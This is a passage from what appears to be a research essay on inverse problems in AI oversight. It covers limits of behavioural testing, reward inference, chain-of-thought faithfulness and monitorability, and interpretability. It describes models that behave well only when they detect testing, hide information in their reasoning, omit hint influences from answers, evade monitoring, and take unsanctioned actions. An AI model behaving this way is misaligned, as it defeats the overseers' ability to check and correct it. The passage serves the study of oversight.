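One of these details, a cyst, still looked realistic after the researchers removed the part of it that affected the readings. When they gave a standard neural network simulated readings from the altered scan, the image it produced didn't contain the cyst. A patient with that cyst could therefore have produced almost the same readings as a patient without it, and the network would have missed it. Another detail, a mass, looked very different after the same change. The readings did contain information about the mass, so a program that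 fitted them couldn't have invented it. So the same scan can be reliable evidence about one abnormality and useless for another.

For a larger test, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 of the resulting pairs. The network's worst-case error was usually more than half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. Because the pairs were constructed and the readings were simulated for a simplified scanner, the results show that such errors are possible, but not how often they affect patients.

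In a test on satellite pictures, a program that sharpened them fourfold came close to the half-diameter bound by predicting values near the middle of the feasible set. This made its pictures less sharp. Another program could easily have produced sharper pictures that looked better to a viewer, yet had a larger worst-case error.

The same concern applies to clinical ratings. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program for faster MRI scans. Image quality was rated good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and no worse than in standard scans in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences also contained new artefacts, features that the imaging process had created. If the last two figures refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of sequences had new artefacts but were rated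 no worse than standard scans. In two patients, new features in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

Hakim and colleagues' figures show that an image can look good and contain something false. They don't show that non-uniqueness caused these artefacts, and not every artefact is a hallucination in the mathematical sense. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reports a favourable comparison of software from the same product family, in which four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which method had produced them. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a rating of image quality doesn't by itself test whether each detail is real.

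*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical research, agrees that hallucinations can arise when several images fit the scanner's readings, and that the risk grows as the scanner takes fewer readings. It still recommends similar caution for deep learning and for conventional ways of speeding up scans.

### Using these measures in oversight

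The half-diameter bound applies to oversight unchanged, because its proof needs only a distance between causes and two causes that could have produced the same evidence. The map from causes to evidence doesn't have to be linear or even have a formula. In the earlier model, where the quality of work equals ability multiplied by effort, work of quality 0.6 fits any ability from 0.6 to 1. The diameter is 0.4, so the best estimate of ability, 0.8, could be wrong by up to 0.2. For work of quality 0.9, the diameter is 0.1, so the best estimate could be wrong by up to 0.05.

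The bound also covers questions with no halfway answer, such as whether an agent deleted a log file to hide a mistake. If the distance between two different answers is set to 1, the bound is one half, which for a judge who guesses at random refers to the chance of being wrong. When both answers fit all the evidence, no judge relying on that evidence can be right more than half the time in both cases. A judge who always gives the same verdict will be right in one case and wrong in the other.

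The instability theorem also carries over if the overseer can measure how similar two pieces of evidence are. If a monitor correctly distinguishes an honest agent from a dishonest one that behaves almost identically, its verdict must depend on a very small difference in behaviour, which the dishonest agent might learn to remove.

The null space, singular values and the condition number are harder to use because they describe linear maps, or maps that are nearly linear for small changes, and an overseer seldom has such a map. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* gives an example of what the overseer lacks. A reference model puts the probability that a patient needs urgent care at 60%. Given the same evidence, a language model assigns 38% to the phrase "urgent review" and 17% to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt changes these to 20% and 35%. The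 total is 55% both times, so adding up phrases with the same meaning removes the effect of the wording.

But the language model comes with no rule for converting between 55% and 60%, so researchers have to learn one from cases where they know both figures. A commercial service may also report probabilities for only some phrases, leaving the observation incomplete. To learn a similar rule for an AI system's aims, overseers would need examples of systems whose aims they already knew.

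Overseers seldom have a natural distance either. Even for images, the usual measures average errors over the whole picture, so a small false lesion hardly affects them. Iagaru and colleagues measure differences only within a region of interest, and leave it to experts to decide how large a difference is harmful. Carelessness and sabotage have no obvious distance between them. The harm from mistaking one for the other often can't serve as a distance, because a distance has to be the same in both directions and the harm often isn't. If trusting a saboteur would do 10 units of harm and distrusting a careless agent would do 2, the overseer should compare those harms directly instead of using the half-diameter bound.

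The overseer also has to decide which causes are possible. If they miss a motive that nobody has thought of, the feasible set will look smaller than it is, just as a collection of scans may lack the image that would reveal an ambiguity. The overseer can therefore rarely calculate the full diameter.

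## Inferring what an AI is trying to do from how it behaves

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses an agent's behaviour to infer what it is trying to achieve. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every step an agent could take, and the agent tries to make the total as large as it can. Its policy is its rule for choosing steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while the inverse problem is to work back from the policy to the reward function.

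Some researchers use these methods to copy an expert's skill, and others to find out what an agent wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only the second use requires the inferred aims to be correct. A machine can copy a pilot well even if it infers the pilot's aims incorrectly, but an overseer asking about an AI's intentions needs to know its actual aims.

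The forward map here is the rule that determines an agent's behaviour from its rewards. The simplest rule is that the agent always takes the best available action. Even if an observer knows the agent follows this rule and sees its whole policy, many reward functions can fit that policy.

### One choice and five reward tables

Suppose an AI agent has written some code. It can ship the code at once, or test it first and then ship it. This gives three states, Written, Tested and Shipped, with three possible steps between them. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.9, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for 90% as much. An overseer sees that the agent always tests first, and considers five reward tables:

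| Table | Written → Tested | Tested → Shipped | Written → Shipped | Total for testing first | Total for shipping at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Shaped | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Averse | 0 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −100 |

With the original table, testing first earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5. None of the other tables gives the agent a reason to act differently, so all five fit its behavior.

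The zero table fits any behaviour because an agent with nothing to gain or lose can't make a mistake. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell responded by treating the task as an optimisation problem, to find a reward function that clearly separates good policies from bad ones. This preference is sensible, but it doesn't come from the observations.

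Doubling every reward, or multiplying them all by any other positive number, changes no comparison between policies. The shaped table is less obvious. It comes from an operation called potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 10 for Tested and 0 for the other two states. The step into Tested gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step out of it loses 10. Because the loss comes one step later, the agent discounts it to 9, so the two changes cancel and the total for each route stays the same. But a person would describe the agent's aim as shipping tested code if they saw the original table, and as testing if they saw the shaped one, where the agent gains nothing when the tested code ships.

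The averse table shows that a perfectly consistent agent reveals little about how strong its preferences are. Shipping untested code is second best in the original table but a disaster in the averse one.

An agent that sometimes takes the worse option reveals more. In a common model, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total that the action leads to and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. If β is 0.5, the agent tests first 88% of the time with the original table, 50% with the zero table, 98% with the doubled table and almost 100% with the averse table. An observer who knows β can therefore tell these four tables apart, but can't tell the original from the shaped table, which also gives 88% because it leaves both totals unchanged.

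### Which ambiguities are harmless

An observer doesn't always need to remove these ambiguities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what the data leave open with what a given purpose can tolerate. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward function R produces, and g(R) the answer that the observer wants. The data are good enough for the purpose if

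f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, all the reward functions that fit must give the same answer, as with questions about x₁ + x₂ = 10.

Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent really is Boltzmann-rational, all the reward functions that fit its policy rank all policies in the same order. For an agent that always acts optimally, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but may rank the rest differently. Those differences matter when something blocks the agent's first choice. Suppose the test server goes down, and the agent can wait, ship the code untested or forge a test report. Years of watching it test code before shipping would not show which of these it prefers.

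Other changes to the environment can also distinguish aims that previously led to the same behavior. If testing took ten steps instead of one, an agent with the original table would expect only 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.5 from testing first, so it would ship at once. An agent with the averse table would still test. Changing the discount factor can distinguish the original table from the shaped one. At γ = 0.4, testing first is worth only 4 with the original table, so the agent ships at once, but it is still worth 9 with the shaped table.

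Positive scaling causes no such trouble, because it preserves the order of policies in every environment. But actions with uncertain outcomes create another ambiguity. Suppose an agent can release an update or leave the system alone, which gives a reward of 0. Half of all releases succeed, and the other half cause an outage. One agent gets 4 for a success and −2 for an outage, while another gets the reverse. Both expect an average of 1 from a release, so both release the update. If the chance of success falls to 20%, the first agent expects −0.8 and stops, while the second expects 2.8 and keeps releasing updates.

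Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. After any change in the probabilities of outcomes, however small, the feasible set (the reward functions that fit the old behaviour) has a diameter of 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

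By the half-diameter bound, any estimate of the agent's reward function could then be wrong by at least 0.5. An observer who ignored the behaviour and guessed that the agent was indifferent to everything would be wrong by at most 0.5. So watching the agent in the old environment doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee about the new one.

That worst case needs extreme rewards. For example, suppose an agent gets −100 for a success and 102 for an outage. When the chance of success rises from 50% to 51%, its average reward falls from 1 to −1.02, so it stops releasing updates. An overseer may have good reasons to think such an agent unlikely, but those reasons can't come from its behaviour. The result about outcomes also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as Skalse and colleagues note. This seems the natural choice for most aims that an overseer would worry about.

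### Errors in the assumed model of the agent

So far the observer has known exactly how the agent's rewards lead to its behaviour. Suppose instead that the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the agent's is really 0.4. With the original table, the agent ships at once, because a reward of 10 one step later is worth only 4 to it now, less than the 5 it gets for shipping untested code. If the observer knows about that 5, they will mistake the agent's impatience for a lack of interest in testing and conclude that shipping tested code is worth at most about 5.6 (5 / 0.9), when the true figure is 10.

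That was a large error in the discount factor, but a tiny one can also make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the standard models of agents, however small the error, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. A distance of 0.5 is typical of two unrelated aims. The same holds for errors in the assumed probabilities of outcomes.

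The three-state example shows why. Suppose the agent has the original table and a discount factor of 0.90, but the observer believes the factor is 0.91. One table that fits the agent's behaviour under that belief gives −901 for testing, 1,000 for shipping tested code and 5 for shipping at once. The observer calculates that testing first earns −901 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 9, which is more than 5. With the true discount factor, testing first earns −1, so the agent's behaviour is a mistake under the reward function the observer has inferred.

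Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect. Consider two Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 0.5. One values testing first 0.02 more than shipping at once and tests first 50.25% of the time, while the other values it 0.02 less and tests first 49.75% of the time. Although the two have opposite preferences, an observer would need about 160,000 choices to identify the right agent with 98% confidence. Skalse and Abate prove that ruling out very small reward functions doesn't remove the problem.

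If the observer is wrong only about β, the error is harmless, because the inferred rewards are off by a constant factor and the order of policies is still correct.

These theorems concern the worst case, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and a method that preferred moderate numbers would never choose the table with −901 and 1,000 in it. Their measure of distance also ignores the strength of preferences, so a mistake about two nearly indifferent agents counts as the largest possible error. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues that are more encouraging in one respect. Wrong models of the agent did cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough by itself to learn both the model of the agent and its rewards from the same behaviour.

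The overseer of a language model doesn't know the rule that leads from the model's aims to its behaviour, or whether the model is maximising a reward at all. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to language models. But they show that much ambiguity can remain even in a far easier case, where the observer knows the rule and sees the agent's whole policy.

### What a finite set of tests can't separate

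In practice, overseers usually give an AI system a limited set of tests and treat good results as evidence of good aims. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on this method that doesn't require the system to maximise anything. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The overseer sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on signs that a test is under way.
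3. Two different sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The tests then can't separate those two sets of aims. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a transcript in terms of the probabilities of the overseer's messages and the system's replies. These are the same for both sets of aims, so each possible transcript has the same probability under both. No way of scoring the transcripts can therefore tell the two sets of aims apart, and repeating the tests doesn't help.

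The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether it holds for real systems. Santos-Grueiro argues that it is plausible for any system as flexible as a large language model, because good behaviour in some situations doesn't determine behaviour in all the others.

The proof doesn't use the second assumption, since two systems can differ in an untested situation without responding to any sign of a test, but the assumption matters in practice. If a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, an overseer who is worried about a particular task can add it to the tests. But a system whose behaviour depends on signs of testing may do that task well in the test and badly in real use. The signs can be as slight as the format of a prompt, and the system doesn't have to understand what they mean.

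Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, the bridge always has visible guardrails. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the simulated real world, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

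Removing the signs that distinguish testing from real use would limit how much a system's behaviour can differ between them. Santos-Grueiro shows that behaviour can differ only to the extent that the system's inputs reveal which is which. If the best possible guess from those inputs is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, the probability of any action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. That could still be a lot. Suppose one-fifth of real cases contain a detail that never appears in a test. The best guess is then right 60% of the time, and a system could behave perfectly in every test but badly in all of those real cases.

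Tests can still expose bad behaviour. Passing them is also evidence of good aims when systems with bad aims are more likely to fail, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that tests are useless or that a system with good results must be deceptive.

### How far a passed test should lower suspicion

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has bad aims. Models with good aims pass a certain test 99% of the time, and models with bad aims pass it 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of bad aims after one pass is

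(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.095 / 0.986 ≈ 9.6%.

One pass therefore hardly changes the overseer's opinion. A failure would change it much more, raising the probability that the model is bad to about 36%, because bad models fail five times as often as good ones.

Many small pieces of evidence can add up. If models with bad aims pass a test 95% of the time and models with good aims pass 99% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds of bad aims by 0.95/0.99. Starting from a 10% probability of bad aims, twenty passes in independent tests lower it to about 4.6%, and a hundred lower it to about 0.2%. But if good and bad models pass equally often, the probability stays at 10% after any number of tests.

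An overseer is unlikely to know which of these cases applies. Suppose the 10% suspicion is split evenly between careless models, which pass 95% of the time, and models that respond to signs of testing and pass as often as good ones. After twenty passes, the probability of bad aims is about 7.4%, not 4.6%. More tests can rule out the careless models but not the others, so the probability never falls below about 5.3%.

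The tests in this example are not independent, because a model that responds to signs of testing in one of them will probably do so in the next. An overseer who treats them as independent will become too confident. The pass rates are also hard to obtain. To measure how often models with bad aims pass, researchers would need a representative collection of such models, including those that behave well when tested.

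### Bounding what an agent will do

An overseer may predict some of an agent's behaviour without fully explaining it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions we can rule out in an environment where the agent hasn't been observed. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it believes will work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we observed it. It could have any beliefs about new environments that are consistent with those beliefs.

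In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. B works for all of these patients, and A works for half of them. Now suppose that every patient takes a second drug that puts their blood pressure in that range. Which treatment will the AI choose?

We can't rule out either treatment, even though B looks like the obvious answer, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond when their blood pressure is in that range. Whatever kept their blood pressure outside the range might also affect the disease. The AI could therefore believe that B works for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. It might think B is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

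With other data, we could rule out A. Suppose that 90% of patients already had blood pressure in the range, and that B again worked for all of them and A for half. The AI must then believe that B works for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 55%, so it will not choose A, whatever else it believes. In general, the bounds are tighter when the new conditions were common in the old environment, or when the overseer has seen the AI in several environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer cannot rule out any decision if they know only that something relevant will change, but not how.

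These theorems assume that the overseer can see what the agent is trying to maximise, here the patients' recovery, but not how the agent thinks the world works. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent with a hidden aim, such as an idea of health that differs slightly from the official measure. If nothing connects the hidden aim to the official one, the overseer can't rule anything out. Suppose instead that the agent's own measure agrees for at least 90% of the patients the official measure counts as healthy. In the original example, the agent might then think B is worse than A by as much as 64 percentage points, up from the earlier limit of 40.

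That assumption alone can never rule out a treatment, because the agent could still count every sick patient as healthy. But suppose the two measures also agree for at least 90% of the patients who are sick by the official measure. In the version with 90% of patients in the range, B works for at least 81% of patients by the agent's measure, and A for at most 59.5%. So even without knowing exactly what the agent is trying to achieve, the overseer can predict that it will not choose A.

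### Conduct and motives

Results like this suggest that overseers need bounds on what an AI system will do, but don't need to know its motives. This is true whenever every aim that fits the evidence leads to the same acceptable conduct. It is clearest when the overseer controls what the system can do, for example by restricting its access to files.

Some questions about an AI's motives may also be unanswerable even when its conduct is predictable. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that an overseer can never rule out that the agent believes this, even if the overseer can see the agent's aim and all the effects of its decisions. The overseer therefore can't settle the question, but could check whether the agent follows a rule about how it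 must treat people.

But when an agent has real freedom to act, predicting its conduct usually requires knowing something about its aims. In the medical example, the overseer could bound the agent's conduct only by assuming that its idea of health was close to the official one. Good test results don't establish this, because an agent with a very different aim might have produced the same results.

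Motives also affect what an overseer should do after something goes wrong. Santos-Grueiro's simulation has a third kind of agent, which relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. Like the agent that takes shortcuts, it does well in tests and badly in real use. Training it on bridges without guardrails might fix this. The same training might teach the shortcut-taking agent to cross those bridges safely, but that agent would still have a reason to take shortcuts, and could do so wherever some other detail distinguished real use from training.

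## Reconstructing how an AI reached its output

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know how an AI system arrived at a particular output, not what its goals are. This is also an inverse problem, in which the process is the cause and the output is the observation. Its difficulty depends on what the overseer can see. They may have only the output, or they may also have the text the model wrote while working, the activity inside the network, or the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

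### With the output alone

Suppose a model answers "C" to a question with four options, and C is correct. It may have worked the answer out, remembered it from its training data, followed a clue in the question or guessed, and the output would be the same in each case. Asking more questions helps rule out guessing, because a model that guesses would get ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). But a perfect score doesn't distinguish a model that reasons from one that has memorised the answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a fundamental limit on studying AI systems through their inputs and outputs.

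A longer output may contain more evidence of its origin. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist, so that a rival who copies the map also copies the fake streets. An unusual error in an essay or a program can likewise reveal its source. But correct, conventional work has few such marks, and, as with the plagiarised story, their absence doesn't prove that the work is original. Effort is also hard to judge. A tidy ten-line function could be a first attempt or a fortieth, and the finished code doesn't include the drafts that would show which.

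### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can use this reasoning trace in place of the missing drafts, but only if it has the right properties. A trace is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. It is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to predict what matters, such as whether the model cheated.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives testable definitions of faithfulness and monitorability. A step in a trace is faithful if the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a given kind of monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does, so monitorability depends partly on the monitor.

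Evidence that a step in a model's reasoning trace influenced its answer doesn't establish that the reasoning is correct. In one case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. When researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the step in the trace played a part in the answer. But a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that a null character in a string would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

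In the second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the researchers added an expert's supposed opinion to the question. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so nobody could confirm that the traces were faithful. The monitor's success isn't strong evidence that the traces are useful, because a rule that used only the final answers did equally well.

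A trace can be unfaithful in several ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- **Rationalisation:** the model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- **Scaffolding:** the model needs the extra computation that it does while writing, but the words don't reflect that computation.
- **Steganography:** the model hides information in its choice or order of words.

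To detect rationalisation, researchers plant a clue in the question and see whether the trace mentions it. To detect scaffolding, they change parts of the trace and see whether the answers get worse as expected. To detect steganography, they reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

### Counting how often models mention a hint

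Planting a clue lets researchers know at least one cause of the answer. They ask a question with and without the clue, and if the answer changes to match the clue, they check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports such a test with multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the clue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

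*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another said that the model itself had chosen B in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model then judged whether the reasoning trace in each case acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was only 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% for a hint from a stolen answer key.

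These figures depend heavily on the method. When Young replaced the judge with a search for key phrases, backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 68.3% to 98.9%, and from seventh place to first. Results for DeepSeek-R1 also vary between experiments. Chua and Evans found 59%, Young found 74.8%, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found 39%, according to Young. Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An overseer therefore can't treat any of these numbers as a model's general rate of honesty.

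Any change to a prompt can tip a close decision, so a few of the models that switched to the hinted answer may have done so for another reason. A model that always mentions planted hints could still omit or misstate influences that nobody planted.

Young's clearest result is that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and never in an answer. An overseer who sees only the final answer, or a developer's edited summary of the reasoning, could miss most of this evidence.

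### Recent models are harder to monitor

Reasoning traces may be becoming less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says the trace contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also reported that Astra can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. If a model can complete a task without a trace, any trace it does write doesn't have to contain the steps that led to the result.

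OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence of steganography, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that outsiders can't compare the companies because they measure monitorability too differently.

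Imperfect traces can still be useful. After OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught these actions, but the system wasn't running at the time.

### Many circuits for one simple function

A developer can record every number the network computes, but a list of billions of multiplications isn't a usable explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out, and for where in the network this happens. They use "circuit" to mean a part of the network that can produce a given behaviour by itself.

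Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for such explanations single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit.

They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR without error when everything else in the network was removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, requiring the neuron's activity to be consistent with the gate's output on every input. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

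One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 0.75. With suitable later neurons, either interpretation can be part of a correct explanation of how a network computes XOR.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they replaced the activity of some neurons with the activity that a different input would produce, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They required a perfect score (an interchange intervention accuracy of 1). They tried two algorithms for XOR and found both, in 159 places altogether.

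When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which may be encouraging for large models that learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a large language model, so we don't know how far the result extends to those models.

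The explanations in these experiments differ in the algorithm or its location, but an overseer may not care about either. An overseer can rely on whatever all members of a feasible set have in common. In all 85 circuits, for example, the output depends on both inputs. But finding one circuit that works does not justify presenting it as the way the network computes its answer.

### The dead salmon test

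Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

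*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar test for AI. Researchers take a network with the same design, give it random weights so that it has learned nothing, and run the same interpretability method on it. If they do this with B random networks, and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the evidence against chance is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

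One experiment applied the test to a probe, a simple classifier used to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probe classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activity of the language model BERT. It did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish its results at any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A probe for parts of speech passed the test in BERT's middle layers, though by a much smaller margin than a comparison with guessing had suggested.

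Random networks do so well because the information is already in the input. The word "dreadful" identifies a bad review, and it still affects a network's activity after passing through layers of random arithmetic. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model has learned to compute or use it.

More than one explanation can pass the test. If a trained network has 85 circuits that all score better than any circuit in a random network, the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

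### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the same evidence. The first is underspecification, which means that the evidence doesn't constrain the explanation enough. For example, many probes can fit the same records of a network's activity but give different results on new inputs. The remedy is to restrict which explanations count, perhaps by allowing only simple ones.

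Overdetermination means that the system itself contains several mechanisms, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. If we remove either neuron, the output still equals X, so A alone, B alone, and the two together are each a perfect circuit.

Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the circuit with both neurons, which is the only complete account, and leaves a tie between A and B. No rule that treats the two neurons alike can break this tie. We can resolve overdetermination by testing the system further, usually by intervening on its parts. If we force A to be 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, so an account with only B is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 similarly rules out the account with only A.

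An overseer who confuses the two problems may apply the wrong remedy. Suppose an agent refuses to delete some records both because a rule forbids it and because the agent expects somebody to check, and either reason would have been enough. An overseer who insists on a single, simple reason might choose the rule, and then be surprised when the rule changes and the agent still refuses.

### Training history from the weights

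The overseer may also ask how the model itself was made, for instance whether its developer trained it on stolen documents. Here the cause is the training data and the observation is the final weights.

Different data can lead to exactly the same weights. Take a model with a single weight, w, which it uses as its prediction for every example. To reduce its average squared error, a standard training step moves w part of the way towards the average of the data:

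w_new = w − η(w − average),

where η sets the size of the step. The examples 2 and 4 have an average of 3, and so do 1 and 5. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.5, both sets of data take it to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and so on towards 3. Even a complete record of the weight during training wouldn't show which examples the developer used.

Similarly, each training step in a large network averages the weight changes computed from a batch of examples, so any two batches with the same average have the same effect. An exact match is harder to arrange when the average covers billions of weights, but a near match can be enough to mislead an overseer. Running the same training twice on different hardware can also produce slightly different weights. If swapping some of the data changes the weights by less than that, the overseer can't detect the swap from the weights.

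A counting argument shows that exact matches must exist for large models too. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so there are 2 to the power of 128 billion possible models. Suppose also that its training text has 15 trillion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Even with only two options for each token, there would be 2 to the power of 15 trillion possible texts. If everything else about the training is fixed, each text leads to one model, so a vast number of different texts must lead to the same model as another text. The argument doesn't identify these texts, however, or show that they differ in any way an overseer would care about.

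So an overseer may not be able to settle a claim about training history from the weights alone. If a developer says it deleted a patient's records and retrained its model, the overseer would have to rule out every dataset that includes the records and produces nearly the same weights. Showing that a document *was* in the data is sometimes easier. If a model can recite a long and unusual passage, it was almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it, though this doesn't show where the developer got it.

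### Recovering the input from hidden states

Some questions about how an AI reached its output have a single answer that an overseer can find. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. Many researchers assumed that different prompts could lead to the same hidden state, because several operations inside the network discard information.

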